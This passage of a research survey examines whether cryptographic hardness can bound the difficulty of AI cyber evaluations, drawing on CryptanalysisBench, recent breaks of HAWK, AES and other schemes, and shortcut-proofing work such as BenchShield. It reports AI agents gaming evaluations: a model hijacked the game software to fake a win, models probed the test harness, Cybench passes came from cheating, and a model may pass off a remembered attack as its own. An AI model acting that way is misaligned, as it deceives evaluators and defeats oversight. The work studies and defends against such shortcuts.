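The larger group contains a challenge set of seven well-known ciphers, including AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. These ciphers scramble data by repeating the same procedure for a number of rounds, and using fewer rounds makes them easier to attack. For each cipher, Fluri and colleagues chose the largest number of rounds with a published attack that is faster than brute force but still too slow to run. For AES, that is 7 of 10 rounds, and the best published attack takes about 2⁹⁹ operations. For a small cipher called Speck, it is 14 of 22 rounds, and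 the best attack takes about 2⁶¹ operations.

These ratings are upper bounds, because a published attack proves only that 2⁹⁹ operations are enough. The only reason to treat them as lower bounds is that many experts have looked for a faster attack and not found one. As with any hardness assumption, the strength of that evidence depends on who has looked.

### What the models broke

Fluri and colleagues tested five models twice on every task and counted a scheme as broken if either run succeeded.

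| Model | Schemes with a known practical attack (of 49) | Other schemes, at full strength | Other schemes, in at least one version (of 142) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 32 | 6 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36 | 8 | 37 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 37 | 9 | 29 |
| GPT-5.5 | 37 | 10 | 31 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 42 | 12 | 61 |

Fluri and colleagues read the logs and found that most passes in the middle column, which counts schemes that had no known practical attack, had little to do with hardness assumptions. The five models broke 14 different schemes at full strength. In ten cases, they exploited a bug in the program that the designers had submitted with the scheme, and a correct program would have resisted the attack. In two more, the written specification left out a detail that mattered for security. Only SpoC and KINDI had a flaw in the design itself.

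SpoC encrypts and authenticates messages on small devices. Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 independently found the same way to recover its 128-bit key after two queries, whereas brute force would take up to 2¹²⁸ tries. Previously published attacks either worked only on weakened versions or needed large amounts of data.

KINDI is a scheme for sharing a secret key. Schemes of this type usually include a check that stops an attacker from learning anything by submitting altered messages. KINDI's designers omitted the check to save computation, and their submission to NIST included a lemma meant to show that the scheme was secure without it. The lemma was that only one encrypted message could produce any given key. This is false, and Mythos 5 used the error to recover the secret key. Fluri and colleagues know of no earlier report of the mistake. A hardness guarantee needs both a sound assumption and a correct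 proof connecting it to the scheme. KINDI's security proof was wrong, and the attack works even if the underlying assumption is true.

Most failures happened because the models ran out of time. On the 49 schemes with known attacks, they usually found the weakness but didn't finish a working script. Fluri and colleagues therefore gave Mythos 5, the strongest of the five, 16 hours per task instead of two, and it broke 47 of the 49 schemes and 75 of the 142. In about 49 of the 57 tasks that went from a failure to a pass, it had already found the weakness during the two-hour run, so a failure within two hours is poor evidence that a model can't find an attack. Two newer models, GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, have no scores because their safeguards blocked the tests.

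### Shortcuts around a formal game

Fresh keys prevent a model from memorizing the answer, but it can still remember a published attack, which works on every key. Success on the 49 schemes with known attacks can therefore come from discovering an attack or from carrying out one that the model read about in training. The agents also had internet access so that they could install software. Their instructions forbade them to look up the scheme, and an audit of the logs found no such searches.

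The logs are not conclusive evidence of what a model remembered. Agents were instructed not to try to recall known solutions, and on one task Mythos 5 wrote that attacks existed but that it had to work from first principles. Fluri and colleagues point out that this instruction may lead a model to present a remembered attack as its own derivation.

They therefore gave three models the published attacks to see how much knowing them helped. Opus 4.8 improved from 36 to 45 schemes, but Sonnet 5 went only from 37 to 40 and Mythos 5 from 42 to 44. On nearly half of the tasks they solved with the attacks available, the models never opened the document. So for the stronger models, writing a working program was a bigger obstacle than knowing the method. This suggests that a pass on an old scheme mainly measures programming and mathematical skill.

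The signature scheme AIMer provides a cleaner test because researchers published an efficient attack on it in May 2026, after the models' reported training cutoffs. The attacker sees the same secret used under many public settings, and the task gets harder as the number of settings falls. The published attack needs only 11 settings and about 33 hours. Fluri and colleagues tested six models with five limits on the number of settings. Two models succeeded with unlimited settings, two others succeeded with both 150 and 25, and none succeeded with 15 or 11. Every successful model used a simpler method than the published one.

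The two models that succeeded with 25 settings, Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7, failed when the number was unlimited. The unlimited version can't be harder, because a solver can ignore the extra settings. The failures must have come from how those particular runs went, so even when tasks have a provable order of difficulty, results may not follow it.

A model can also attack the software that runs the game. In an early version of the benchmark, an OpenAI model took control of this software and faked a win, which the verifier accepted. In the later tests, most models that concluded a full-strength scheme was secure spent their remaining time looking for faults in the testing software. The exception was Opus 4.8, which usually conceded.

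### Why difficulty is hard to scale

An evaluator would like a series of tasks that get harder in small steps, to see how far each new model gets. Hash puzzles allow this, since each additional bit doubles the work, but ciphers mostly don't. The best attacks on AES take roughly 2¹⁶ operations at 5 rounds, 2⁴⁰ at 6 and 2¹⁰⁰ at 7. At a billion operations a second, a computer would need less than a thousandth of a second, about 18 minutes and 40 trillion years, respectively. No whole number of AES rounds gives a task that would take a well-equipped laboratory a month.

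Many schemes have no rounds to remove, or nobody has studied the effect of removing them. These schemes have several parameters that depend on one another, and changing one can make the scheme collapse. For these, Fluri and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 read the specification and propose three weaker versions. An attack was supposed to take 2³⁰ to 2⁴⁰ operations on the easy version, 2⁴⁰ to 2⁶⁰ on the medium one and 2⁶⁰ to 2⁸⁰ on the hard one. They had no reliable way to check whether a version was in its intended range.

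The process sometimes introduced weaknesses unrelated to the scheme. The weakened version of one hash function ignored the last part of the message. In another scheme, one parameter shrank, but a part of the program that depended on it stayed at full size. The verifier didn't detect these faults. Each model used them to pass eight or nine tasks, and these passes are unintended solutions in the ordinary sense.

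A rough calculation shows that the labels on the hard versions are weak evidence of their difficulty. The test machine had eight processor cores, and the attack script could run for two hours. If each core did a billion operations a second, the script could do about 2⁴⁶ operations in total. Yet Mythos 5 passed 17 percent of the hard versions. Either it found attacks that needed at least 16,000 times fewer operations than the intended minimum of 2⁶⁰, or those versions were easier than their labels. Fluri and colleagues classify only about eight of these passes as real cryptanalysis, and overestimated difficulty may explain part of the success even in those.

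Real cryptanalysis became much rarer as the versions got harder. Mythos 5 broke 38 easy versions this way, and the other models broke between 13 and 21. On the hard versions, those four managed about one each. So the order of difficulty was broadly right, though the numbers attached to it were unreliable. Attacks on weakened versions also often depend on the weakening, so breaking a weakened version reveals little about the full scheme.

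A prize competition for the McEliece cryptosystem, which some designers have used for planted puzzles, had a more extreme problem with its labels. The Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates ran it in 2023 and 2024 and labeled each challenge with the exponent of a simple brute-force search. By the deadline, the hardest challenge anybody had solved was number 83. Saarinen (2026), in *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, reports a new attack, discovered in experiments with AI, that solves number 252 on a laptop in about six minutes, while number 129 took four and a half hours on a server with 80 gigabytes of memory. The labels were therefore wrong about which challenges were harder as well as how hard they were, because the attack depends on features of the parameters that a count of possible keys doesn't reflect. It works only for particular parameters, and most of the recent attacks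 of this type would still need more than 2²⁵⁶ operations against the standardized version of McEliece.

### Ratings that fell in 2026

A difficulty rating based on the best published attack lasts until somebody publishes a better one. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 28, 2026) reported several such attacks, all found with a model called Claude Mythos Preview.

| Target | Best attack before | New attack |
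|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256, a small version of a signature scheme | 2⁶⁴ | 2³⁸ |
| HAWK-512 | 2¹⁵⁰ | 2¹⁰⁸ |
| HAWK-1024 | 2²⁸⁸ | 2¹⁸² |
| AES with 7 of 10 rounds | about 2⁹⁹ | 200 to 800 times faster |
| LEA, a cipher for small devices, with 13 of 24 rounds | 2⁸⁶ | under an hour on a desktop computer |

HAWK is a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. NIST admitted it to a third round of expert review in May 2026, after it had passed two rounds over two years. Its designers offered HAWK-256 as a target for attackers and never intended it for use (The Hacker News, 2026). HAWK-512 and HAWK-1024 were the versions with official security levels.

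The new attack recovers a HAWK-256 key in a few hours on one server. It needs about 67 million times less computation than previously estimated, so if it takes three hours, the old estimate implied roughly 23,000 years. Finding and checking the attack took about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing at Anthropic's prices. The researcher who supervised the model had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on the lattices that HAWK uses.

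Anthropic describes the result as cutting HAWK's key strength in half. Straznickas and Weis report smaller reductions for the larger versions in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*. The exponent falls by 28 percent for HAWK-512 and 37 percent for HAWK-1024. Breaking either version is still far beyond any computer, but a designer who had promised that breaking HAWK-512 would take 2¹⁵⁰ steps would have overstated the number by a factor of about four trillion.

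There had been warnings about HAWK's security. Van Gent and Pulles (2025) proved that an attacker who knew a certain kind of hidden symmetry in HAWK's lattice could halve the number of security bits. Nobody had found a usable symmetry, and HAWK's security rating depended on that remaining true. In 2024, other researchers had discovered a symmetry that broke an earlier assumption behind HAWK, and the designers rewrote the assumption to allow for that case. Saarinen observes that HAWK's proofs became more rigorous over time while the hardness claims beneath them became less clean. A recently repaired assumption deserves less trust than its current wording suggests.

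A published attack can also be wrong. In June 2026, four researchers proposed an attack on HAWK that would have been far more damaging, because its running time would grow only as a fixed power of the key size. The attack relied on four unproved rules of thumb. Saarinen spent two days implementing it with the help of AI models and found that one of the rules failed. The crucial step succeeded in 17 of 2,467 trials at a very small size and in none of 51 trials at twice that size. Anyone who had relied on the paper would have rated HAWK much weaker than it was. One of the researchers, Cong Ling, later wrote on NIST's discussion forum that "AI has beaten humans at cryptanalysis", and listed human error and human slowness among the lessons.

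HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after Anthropic's announcement, and NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures*, last updated on October 13, lists it as withdrawn. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) reports that a separate team had used GPT-5.6 to attack the scheme with a different mathematical approach, so the discovery doesn't seem to have depended on a particular model or a lucky run.

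The AES result is smaller but more surprising, because cryptographers have studied AES more than almost any other cipher and the previous record for 7 rounds dated from 2013. Once a researcher had persuaded the model to try, it worked almost alone for about a week, again at a cost of roughly $100,000. It improved the attack by a factor of 200 to 800, which lowers the complexity from 2⁹⁹ to between 2⁸⁹ and 2⁹¹. Nobody can run the attack, because it requires the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choosing, and it does not affect the full cipher.

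Nobody can run the attack, so people had to check the mathematics. Two researchers at Anthropic needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. CryptanalysisBench would have recorded the attack as a failure, because its verifier accepts only scripts that win a game within the time limit. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge this gap and suggest that future versions could let agents submit formal proofs instead. Until then, the benchmark can miss progress that would make its ratings out of date. The attack on 13-round LEA is easier to trust because anyone can pick a random key and check that the program recovers it.

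Claimed difficulty levels also collapsed before AI took part. SIKE, another scheme meant to resist quantum computers, reached the fourth round of a NIST competition before Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru found an attack that broke it completely in about an hour on a laptop. No practical increase in key size would have saved SIKE, whereas larger keys could have restored HAWK's reduced security, though HAWK would have lost its main advantages.

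SIKE is also one of the 49 schemes with known attacks in CryptanalysisBench, and none of the five models broke it in two hours. Mythos 5 broke it after 8.9 hours when the limit was 16 hours. For an agent, most of the difficulty is evidently in writing the attack program, which involves specialized mathematics, rather than in running it for an hour. If tasks were rated by the number of operations the attack takes, SIKE would be among the easiest in the benchmark, but it was one of the hardest for these models.

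### The lattice results of November 2026

Anthropic states that the attack on the HAWK scheme doesn't affect lattice cryptography in general. On November 30, the company published results about the wider field. Some weakened the field's assumptions and others strengthened them.

Cryptographers use two kinds of lattices. Structured lattices have a repeating algebraic pattern, which allows shorter keys and faster programs, and several NIST standards rely on them. Unstructured lattices are less efficient but give an attacker less to exploit. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains that the main result is a new quantum algorithm for certain problems on structured lattices. Its running time is quasi-polynomial, meaning it grows faster than any fixed power of the problem size n but far more slowly than 2ⁿ.

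A running time of this type has the form n^(c·log n) for some constant c. The standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA use n = 256, whose base-2 logarithm is 8, so the formula gives 2^(64c). That would be 2⁶⁴ operations if c were 1, which would be worrying, but 2¹⁰²⁴ if c were 16. The review group estimates that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of these standards. Previously known attacks need far fewer operations, and even those are far beyond practical reach. The standards also increase their security by adding more components of size 256, not by increasing n, whereas the new algorithm gains most when n increases.

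In the same documents, Anthropic reported no improvement in quantum attacks on unstructured lattices, and none in ordinary attacks on mainstream systems of either kind. Some of its other findings strengthened the theory behind unstructured lattices, and the review group regards all this as meaningful evidence that they are secure against quantum computers. Ajtai's reduction from worst-case to random lattices still rests on an assumption, but a very capable model has now looked for better attacks on it without finding any. How strongly this supports the assumption depends on how hard the model tried, so the group urged AI companies to publish what they attempted, which systems resisted attack, and how much effort they spent on each.

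Experts disagreed more about emphasis than about facts. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, wrote that the structured problems could no longer count as hard for quantum computers, and that researchers often reduce impractical constants. Years earlier, he had asked why NIST relied on structured lattices when larger keys would have avoided the risk. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advised organizations already using the standards to do nothing for now, although their key strengths needed reassessment. The review group recommended continuing the transition to the new standards but expected someone to improve the attack soon.

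Aaronson judged the assumption as the problem grows without limit, while the others judged particular key sizes. An evaluation task always has a particular size, so the others' judgment is the relevant one for a task designer. An agent in a test environment also has no large quantum computer, so a puzzle based on structured lattices would be about as hard for it in December as it was in October. The review group mentions recent attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers and follow from the refutation of the exponential-time hypothesis, but they are only slightly faster than exponential time.

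### Attacks that nobody has published

Within a few days, the published record proved incomplete. On December 2, US security agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) quotes the agencies as seeing no "immediate and widespread threat". In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that each had found weaknesses while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). These weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and are unrelated to the lattice papers or the post-quantum standards. Both companies plan to move their systems to those standards by mid-2027, several years ahead of schedule.

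*OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies will not publish their methods. This may be the right decision for public safety, but it undermines the practice of rating tasks by the best published attack. Until recently, cryptographers could assume that a major improvement would be published fairly soon, at least if an academic had found it. Now outside evaluators know that some ratings are too high but can't tell by how much. Evaluators inside the two companies may know more, so they and independent evaluators could interpret the same score differently.

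Later models can rediscover the methods even if they are withheld. The unreleased models had no published attack to copy, and two companies separately found weaknesses. If a future model breaks a task rated at 2¹⁰⁰ in an afternoon, an outside evaluator may mistake an attack the company has known about for months for a historic discovery. The evaluator would be right that the model can break the scheme, but would overestimate how far ahead of everyone else the model is.

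### Two readings of a break

One interpretation of these events is that hardness assumptions failed as a measuring tool. Two years of expert review showed that HAWK-256 was hard for those experts, and a model then reduced the computation needed to attack it by a factor of 67 million in two and a half days of work. On this reading, an assumption that only people have tested doesn't guarantee any level of difficulty for a solver that is better at mathematics than they are. This is a serious problem for planted instances and proof-of-work puzzles, because if the assumption fails, a model can pass with far less computation than the designer credits it with.

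The other reading starts from an advantage Fluri and colleagues claim for their benchmark: every working attack on a real scheme counts. When a task is meant to test whether a model can break cryptography, the evaluator is looking for attacks that need less computation than anyone expected. A model that discovers such an attack itself has shown the ability, so the failure of the assumption is a result of the test rather than a flaw in it.

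The second reading is right about cases like SpoC. If the best known attack on a scheme takes 2⁸⁰ operations and an agent limited to 2⁵⁰ operations breaks it, the evaluator can conclude that the agent had a method that takes about a billion times fewer operations. This conclusion holds even if the scheme is insecure, as long as the agent attacked the scheme as designed and found the method itself.

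Those conditions are hard to meet, however. Of the 14 schemes that models broke at full strength, only two had a flaw in the design. The other passes show skill at finding faults in programs and specifications, which matters for hacking, but they aren't evidence about cryptanalysis. Passes that depended on a badly weakened version, a remembered paper or a hijacked game are even weaker evidence. The security game shows only whether an attack worked, so Fluri and colleagues had to read the logs to separate these cases, and even the logs were inconclusive for remembered attacks.

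The first reading applies to any number attached to a pass or a failure. A model that breaks a task rated 2⁶⁴ has not shown that it can handle everything rated lower, since the rating may have been wrong for that scheme. Failures are even harder to interpret, because nobody has a reference solution at full strength for most of the 142 schemes, and some of them probably have no practical attack at all, as Fluri and colleagues point out. When a model fails to break such a scheme, the evaluator can't tell whether the model was too weak or the scheme was sound.

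## How much of a guarantee carries over to agentic and cyber tasks

In CryptanalysisBench, a security game sets the rules, but most of the full-strength breaks came from bugs in programs rather than better mathematics. The designer of an ordinary hacking task has even less control. The task may contain a hard mathematical problem, but it also has a web server, an operating system, a network and a grading script, and the agent can try to exploit any of them.

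### From a hard problem to a meaningful pass

Even if a task contains a hard core problem, passing the task is evidence that the agent solved that problem only if four premises hold.

| Premise | What a designer can prove | What only testing can support |
|---|---|---|
| The core problem is hard | A lower bound, usually under a hardness assumption | The assumption itself |
| Every route to the flag goes through the core | The security of a very small target against a stated kind of attacker | The security of real software |
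| The verifier accepts nothing else | That a string comparison accepts only the exact flag | That a visible effect or a written answer reflects the intended work |
| The environment leaks nothing | That a simplified model of the environment has no leak | That the real machines and settings match the model |

An agent needs only one route, so a task is only as hard as its easiest route. If solving the core problem takes 2⁸⁰ operations but a forgotten copy of the flag can be found with three commands, the agent needs only those three commands to pass. Closing 19 of 20 equally easy shortcuts leaves the task as easy as before. Small doubts about each premise also add up. If possible mistakes in the four premises are independent, a designer who is 90 percent sure of each should be only about 66 percent sure of all four.

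*Every Model Cheats* (2026) reports that on five of 23 medium-difficulty Cybench tasks, every pass under the baseline prompt came from cheating. Four of the five were cryptography tasks. Three of those four had 20 passes between them, and no model had solved any of the three honestly, so the difficulty of the cryptography had no effect on those 20 results.

If all four premises hold, a pass shows that the agent solved the core problem. This may or may not demonstrate a dangerous ability, depending on the problem. For example, a hash puzzle can satisfy all four premises and still measure only computing power.

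### Random flags and other secrets

The simplest guarantee, that a random flag is hard to guess, carries over best. If the designer draws a flag of 128 random bits, each guess is right with probability 2⁻¹²⁸. An agent that tried a billion different flags a second for a year would have about one chance in 10²² of finding it. This calculation needs no unproved assumption and applies to every model, including future ones. As with a four-digit flag, the guarantee holds only if nothing else in the task reveals the flag.

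How hard a secret is to guess depends on the number of plausible candidates, not on its length. In November 2026, the cryptocurrency executive Charles Hoskinson posted a hash of the title of Anthropic's unreleased paper on lattices. The hash was meant to let him prove later that he had known the title, while keeping it secret in the meantime. Aaronson recounts that Michael DeBono soon recovered the title with the help of two AI models, Gemini and Fable, by guessing plausible titles until one matched.

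The title has 16 words. If they were random words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there would be 10⁶⁴ possibilities, far too many to search. But rumors about the topic were circulating, and researchers phrase their titles in predictable ways. If that left ten places with four plausible choices each, there would be about a million candidates, which a laptop could hash in about a second. The guessing did not exploit a weakness in the hash function. If Hoskinson had added 128 random bits to the title before hashing it, the same guesses would have matched nothing.

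Even a random flag loses its protection if the task gives the agent enough information to work it out. *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges* (2025) describes a generator that draws a random flag, encrypts it with randomly chosen settings and adds a short story written by a language model. In one type of task, the cipher shifts each letter by the same distance, between 1 and 25 places, so the agent has only 25 candidates to check, however long the flag is. The designers intended the agent to break the cipher, but the flag's randomness therefore only prevents the agent from guessing the flag without using the encrypted message.

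Fresh flags prevent a model from passing a task by recalling the answer, but it can still pass by recalling the method. *Capture the Flags* (2026) creates families of tasks by rewriting existing ones without changing what their programs do. The variants look different from anything in the training data, but an exploit that a model remembers will work on the whole family.

Some software defenses also depend on random secrets, so similar bounds might be provable for them. *The Meaning of Attack-Resistant Systems* (Ganesh, Banescu and Ochoa, 2015) proposes a strategy for such proofs. The designer identifies the random secret behind the defense and proves that attacks succeed at most a constant factor more often than guesses at that secret. The designer then proves that the attacker can't learn much about the secret by studying and using the program.

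Ganesh and colleagues' main example is a defense that scrambles a program's machine instructions with a random key and unscrambles each one just before it runs. If an attacker inserts code without knowing the key, unscrambling turns that code into nonsense. For a 32-bit ARM processor, they calculate that the first inserted instruction will be valid with probability at most 2⁻²⁵, or about one in 34 million. A valid instruction is actually much more likely than this, because they count only kinds of instruction and ignore the many register numbers and values that each kind can contain. But attackers still have to guess the key to run the program they want.

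This guarantee covers only attackers who insert new code. Another class of attack reuses code already in the program, and the basic version of the defense does nothing against it. Cryptographers define the adversary as any program with limited resources. Ganesh and colleagues consider such a general definition impossible at present for software attacks, because new techniques keep violating defenders' assumptions. They also warn that proving a program doesn't leak its key can be harder than proving it has no memory errors, and a program without memory errors wouldn't need the defense.

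### Why discovery has no lower bound

A capture-the-flag task must contain a flaw, or nobody could pass it. Cryptography is the largest of Cybench's six categories, with 16 of the 40 tasks. Zhang and colleagues define it as finding misuse of cryptography or mistakes in its implementation. The underlying ciphers may be sound, because the agent isn't supposed to break them. In one of the simplest tasks, the cipher has no secret key, so anyone with the code can work out how to reverse it.

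*AICrypto* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes 150 cryptographic capture-the-flag tasks collected from competitions. One task encrypts the same message twice with RSA, a public-key encryption scheme whose security depends on the difficulty of factoring. Both encryptions use the same product of two random 512-bit primes, but with different exponents. Factoring the product would take an enormous amount of computation with published methods. But this way of encrypting is a textbook mistake, and a solver who recognizes it can recover the message almost instantly without factoring. OpenAI's o3 model recognized the mistake and wrote a short script that recovered the message.

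The difficulty of factoring therefore contributes nothing to a lower bound for this task. A bound on computation applies to every solver, so if the reference solution runs in one second, no valid bound can exceed one second. Coming up with the script is difficult, but complexity theory offers no lower bound on that difficulty. A designer who hides a random key can count the guesses a solver would need, but has nothing comparable to count when the solver must notice a mistake in code it can read.

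General results about finding exploits don't fill this gap. Checking whether a program can ever reach a forbidden state is PSPACE-hard, and so at least as hard as every problem in NP, but like NP-hardness, this describes the worst case. Ganesh and colleagues point out that it doesn't establish how hard a given program is to exploit.

Cryptographers can prove that some planted flaws are hard to find. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) considers a dishonest company that trains a classifier for a client and builds in a secret way to change its decisions. With one construction, anyone who could detect this backdoor by querying the model could also break a digital signature scheme. Other constructions stay undetectable even to someone who can inspect the whole model, under assumptions such as the worst-case hardness of lattice problems. These are real lower bounds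 on discovery, but they apply to everyone who lacks the key. The best human expert would fail along with the weakest model, so the bounds don't help an evaluator distinguish skilled solvers from unskilled ones.

Without a lower bound, the difficulty of a flaw depends on who is looking for it. Wang and colleagues tested 17 models, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved 56 percent of the 150 tasks with three attempts at each. Human experts solved 81 percent of a subset of 100. The models did well on famous weaknesses and poorly on lattice problems. By July 2026, *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) listed common RSA weaknesses and basic mistakes in using AES among the flaws that leading agents exploit reliably. It listed advanced lattice problems and challenges that require new algebra as areas where people could still contribute. Tasks in the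 first group had become easy even though neither the mathematics nor the tasks had changed.

### Unknown flaws in the target and its surroundings

A designer who wanted to prove that every route to the flag uses the planted flaw would have to prove that the target has no other exploitable flaw. Dullien's *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* shows what such a proof takes, even for a tiny program. The program stores up to 5,000 pairs of 32-bit numbers, each a password and its secret, and releases a secret only when given its password. Dullien defines the program's security with a game in which the defender stores a random secret under a random password and the attacker tries to obtain the secret by sending messages to the program. The attacker may also flip any one bit of the program's memory, once, at any time.

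Dullien wrote the program in two ways. The first keeps the pairs in a plain table. Dullien proved that whatever an attacker achieves with the bit flip, another attacker could achieve without it in at most 10,000 extra steps. So an attacker who takes k steps obtains the secret with probability at most (k + 10,000)/2³², or about one in 390,000 when k is 1,000. The second is faster because it links the entries with pointers, which are numbers that record where the next entry is, but an attacker can extract the secret with a single well-chosen bit flip. The two versions behave identically in normal use, so ordinary testing would not reveal the difference.

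Dullien calls such statements "supremely difficult" to make about complex systems and expects most programs with memory flaws to be exploitable if the attacker has enough time to prepare. Attackers have repeatedly exploited memory flaws that experts had dismissed as harmless. Designers who use real software as a target are therefore poorly placed to rule out shortcuts. CVE-Bench's developers found that agents could reach its goals by routes the evaluation didn't capture, and they revised the tasks in *CVE-Bench v2.0*.

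The environment contains more software with unknown flaws. In *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026) conclude that the environment has to be more secure than the target. If the target is a well-tested cryptographic library and the evaluation runs on an average Linux system, the agent may find it easier to escape from its container than to find a subtle flaw in the library. This limits what a hard core problem can guarantee, because making the problem harder also makes it more likely that the easiest route is somewhere else. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest having agents attack the environment and treating it as secure if, for example, $10,000 worth of attempts fail, though they add that this is not a guarantee.

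Closing off the environment completely would prevent some leaks but could make the task less realistic. CAISI found that agents used the internet mostly to install software. On cryptography tasks, some also consulted FactorDB, a public database of known factorizations. An agent that finds its number there skips the factoring, although CAISI counts this as legitimate use. CAISI now runs its coding evaluations fully offline but lets agents in its cyber evaluations install packages and visit approved sites.

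### Tasks that test knowledge or persuasion

Some evaluations aren't built on a hard mathematical problem. Besides its hacking tasks, the benchmark from Wang and colleagues has 135 multiple-choice questions about cryptography. A blind guess on a question with five options is right a fifth of the time, and a solver that can look up the answer doesn't need to understand it. OpenAI's o3 answered 97.8 percent correctly, while the best of three human experts scored 94.1 percent. Knowing a fact requires no minimum amount of computation, so Wang and colleagues could only make memorized answers less useful, by rewording every question and changing the numbers in calculations.

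The benchmark also has 30 proof problems, whose answers are hard to verify. Two language models score each proof against a rubric that experts wrote. On 306 answers, their scores had a correlation of 0.90 with those of human graders. But the experts also found critical flaws in proofs that had looked correct at first. Nobody can prove that such a grader accepts only valid proofs.

Persuasion is even harder to formalize. If the task is to change someone's mind, the verifier is that person's reaction, and no definition separates the intended ways of producing that reaction from the others.

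### Attempts at formal verification

No one appears to have published a proof that a complete evaluation environment allows only the intended route to a solution. Researchers have proved narrower properties and tested broader ones.

A designer can prove that a cyber task contains its intended flaw. *Automating the Generation of Cyber Range Virtual Scenarios with VSDL* (2020) presents a language for describing cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for security exercises. The designer lists the features an exercise needs, such as a particular vulnerability, and a program searches for a network that has all of them. If it finds one, it translates the design into scripts that build the network. Excluding unintended routes would take more than finding one network that fits the description, because the program would have to cover everything an agent might do in that network.

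Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026), in *BenchShield*, come closest to a proof that excludes shortcuts. They modeled an evaluation as a sequence of stages, from setup through the agent's work to grading and the release of results. They wrote the model in TLA+, a language for precise descriptions of systems, which allows a program called a model checker to search the model's possible states for violations. The checker tests six conditions:

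- The agent can't see material that should stay hidden.
- The agent can't change anything that belongs to the grader.
- Only declared files pass from the agent to the grader.
- The reported score comes from the grader.
- A crash, a timeout or a malformed result never counts as a pass.
- Logs, feedback and leftovers from earlier runs reveal nothing they shouldn't.

The checker also confirms that an honest route to a pass exists, because an environment that blocked every action would satisfy all six conditions.

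The proof does not cover a seventh condition, that an accepted result means what the designer intended. Zheng and colleagues only record it as a question for reviewers. In one task, the agent had to work out which records in a telecom dataset belonged together. It found the answers in a public repository, converted them to the required format and passed. The submitted file was the right kind and in the right place, and nothing in it showed where the answers had come from.

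The proof also covers only the model of the environment, not the machines. Zheng and colleagues have to trust the operating system and the container software to enforce the restrictions they report. In the model, running the grader in a separate environment completely blocks violations of three of the first four conditions. When Zheng and colleagues examined 178 real tasks with known exploits, the same measure removed those exploits from 82 to 95 percent of the affected tasks, depending on which of the four conditions was violated. Some of the other tasks remained exposed because the model treats everything on the public web as public, even a leaked answer key. None of the isolation measures they tried affected failures that count as passes or violations of the seventh condition.

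These tasks came from general agent benchmarks, where obtaining protected material is always a violation. But in a capture-the-flag task, the agent is supposed to obtain protected material, namely the flag. The designer would have to specify one permitted way of reaching the flag, and the model would need enough detail about the target to distinguish that way from all the others.

Other projects rely on running the tasks. *ScenarioForge* (2026) uses language models to write cyber exercises, then deploys each one to check that its services work and its goal is achievable, rather than trusting the models' descriptions. The project has released 226 scenarios. Deployment catches exercises that don't work, but a working exercise can still have a second way to reach the goal.

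Ghosh (2026), in *Signed RL Environments*, tests each task directly for shortcuts before releasing it. A set of honest solutions must all receive full marks, and a set of scripted cheats must all score zero. The three released tasks come with 4 different honest solutions and 40 cheats. The grader reads a signed record that the agent can't alter, rather than the agent's own account of its work, and judges actions by their effects, so rewording a command makes no difference. Calibration runs still revealed a hole in one grader, which Ghosh then closed. The failed cheats are good evidence that those 40 methods don't work, but much weaker evidence about methods nobody has scripted.

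### The case for and against partial guarantees

The best argument for partial guarantees is that they remove whole classes of shortcut with very little effort. One line of code can generate a random flag that no model will ever guess, and fresh instances make stored answers useless. Neither protection weakens as models improve, whereas a list of known tricks goes out of date. Putting the grader in a separate environment is less certain to work, because an agent might break out of its own environment, but this separation removed most of the known exposures that Zheng and colleagues studied for the first four conditions. Their check of the recorded events takes under two minutes per run and doesn't call a language model. Excluding a class of shortcut in advance also leaves reviewers with less to look for in the logs.

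The main argument against hardness guarantees is that designers who want proofs may choose tasks that are easy to prove things about. Proofs are easiest for small programs with exact answers, closed networks and secrets of known size. Serious attackers face large systems with many flaws that nobody has listed, and they often succeed by finding a route the defenders didn't plan for. Abdelnabi and colleagues describe cheating and competence in security tasks as "expressions of the same underlying capability". If a designer proves that a target has only one way in, the task can't measure whether a model would have found another.

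Abdelnabi and colleagues discuss the opposite approach of testing agents on systems in current use, as bug bounty programs do. Such tests are realistic, but they could damage real systems, and their results are hard to compare over time. The group suggests combining a stable set of tasks with a changing set drawn from recent vulnerabilities and competitions. A designer who insisted on proving every premise would be left with tasks about as complicated as Dullien's password table.

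A partial guarantee may also make people trust a result too much. Cybench's verifier is as strict as possible, accepting only the exact flag, but it did not prevent the 20 cheated passes on the three cryptography tasks.

The objection about realism applies to some guarantees more than others. Random flags, fresh secrets and a separate grader don't limit how complicated the target can be, so using them sacrifices almost no realism. Proving that every solution must go through the core is much more restrictive, because it currently requires a target simple enough to analyze completely.

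## Unintended solutions recorded in cyber and agent evaluations

Agent evaluations log the agent's commands, so evaluators can check how it passed. Since 2025, several evaluators have published findings from their own logs. In most of the shortcuts they describe, the model found an answer it could access or produced an effect that the verifier wrongly accepted as success. Almost none of the shortcuts were in the mathematical core of a task.

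### CAISI's review of old logs

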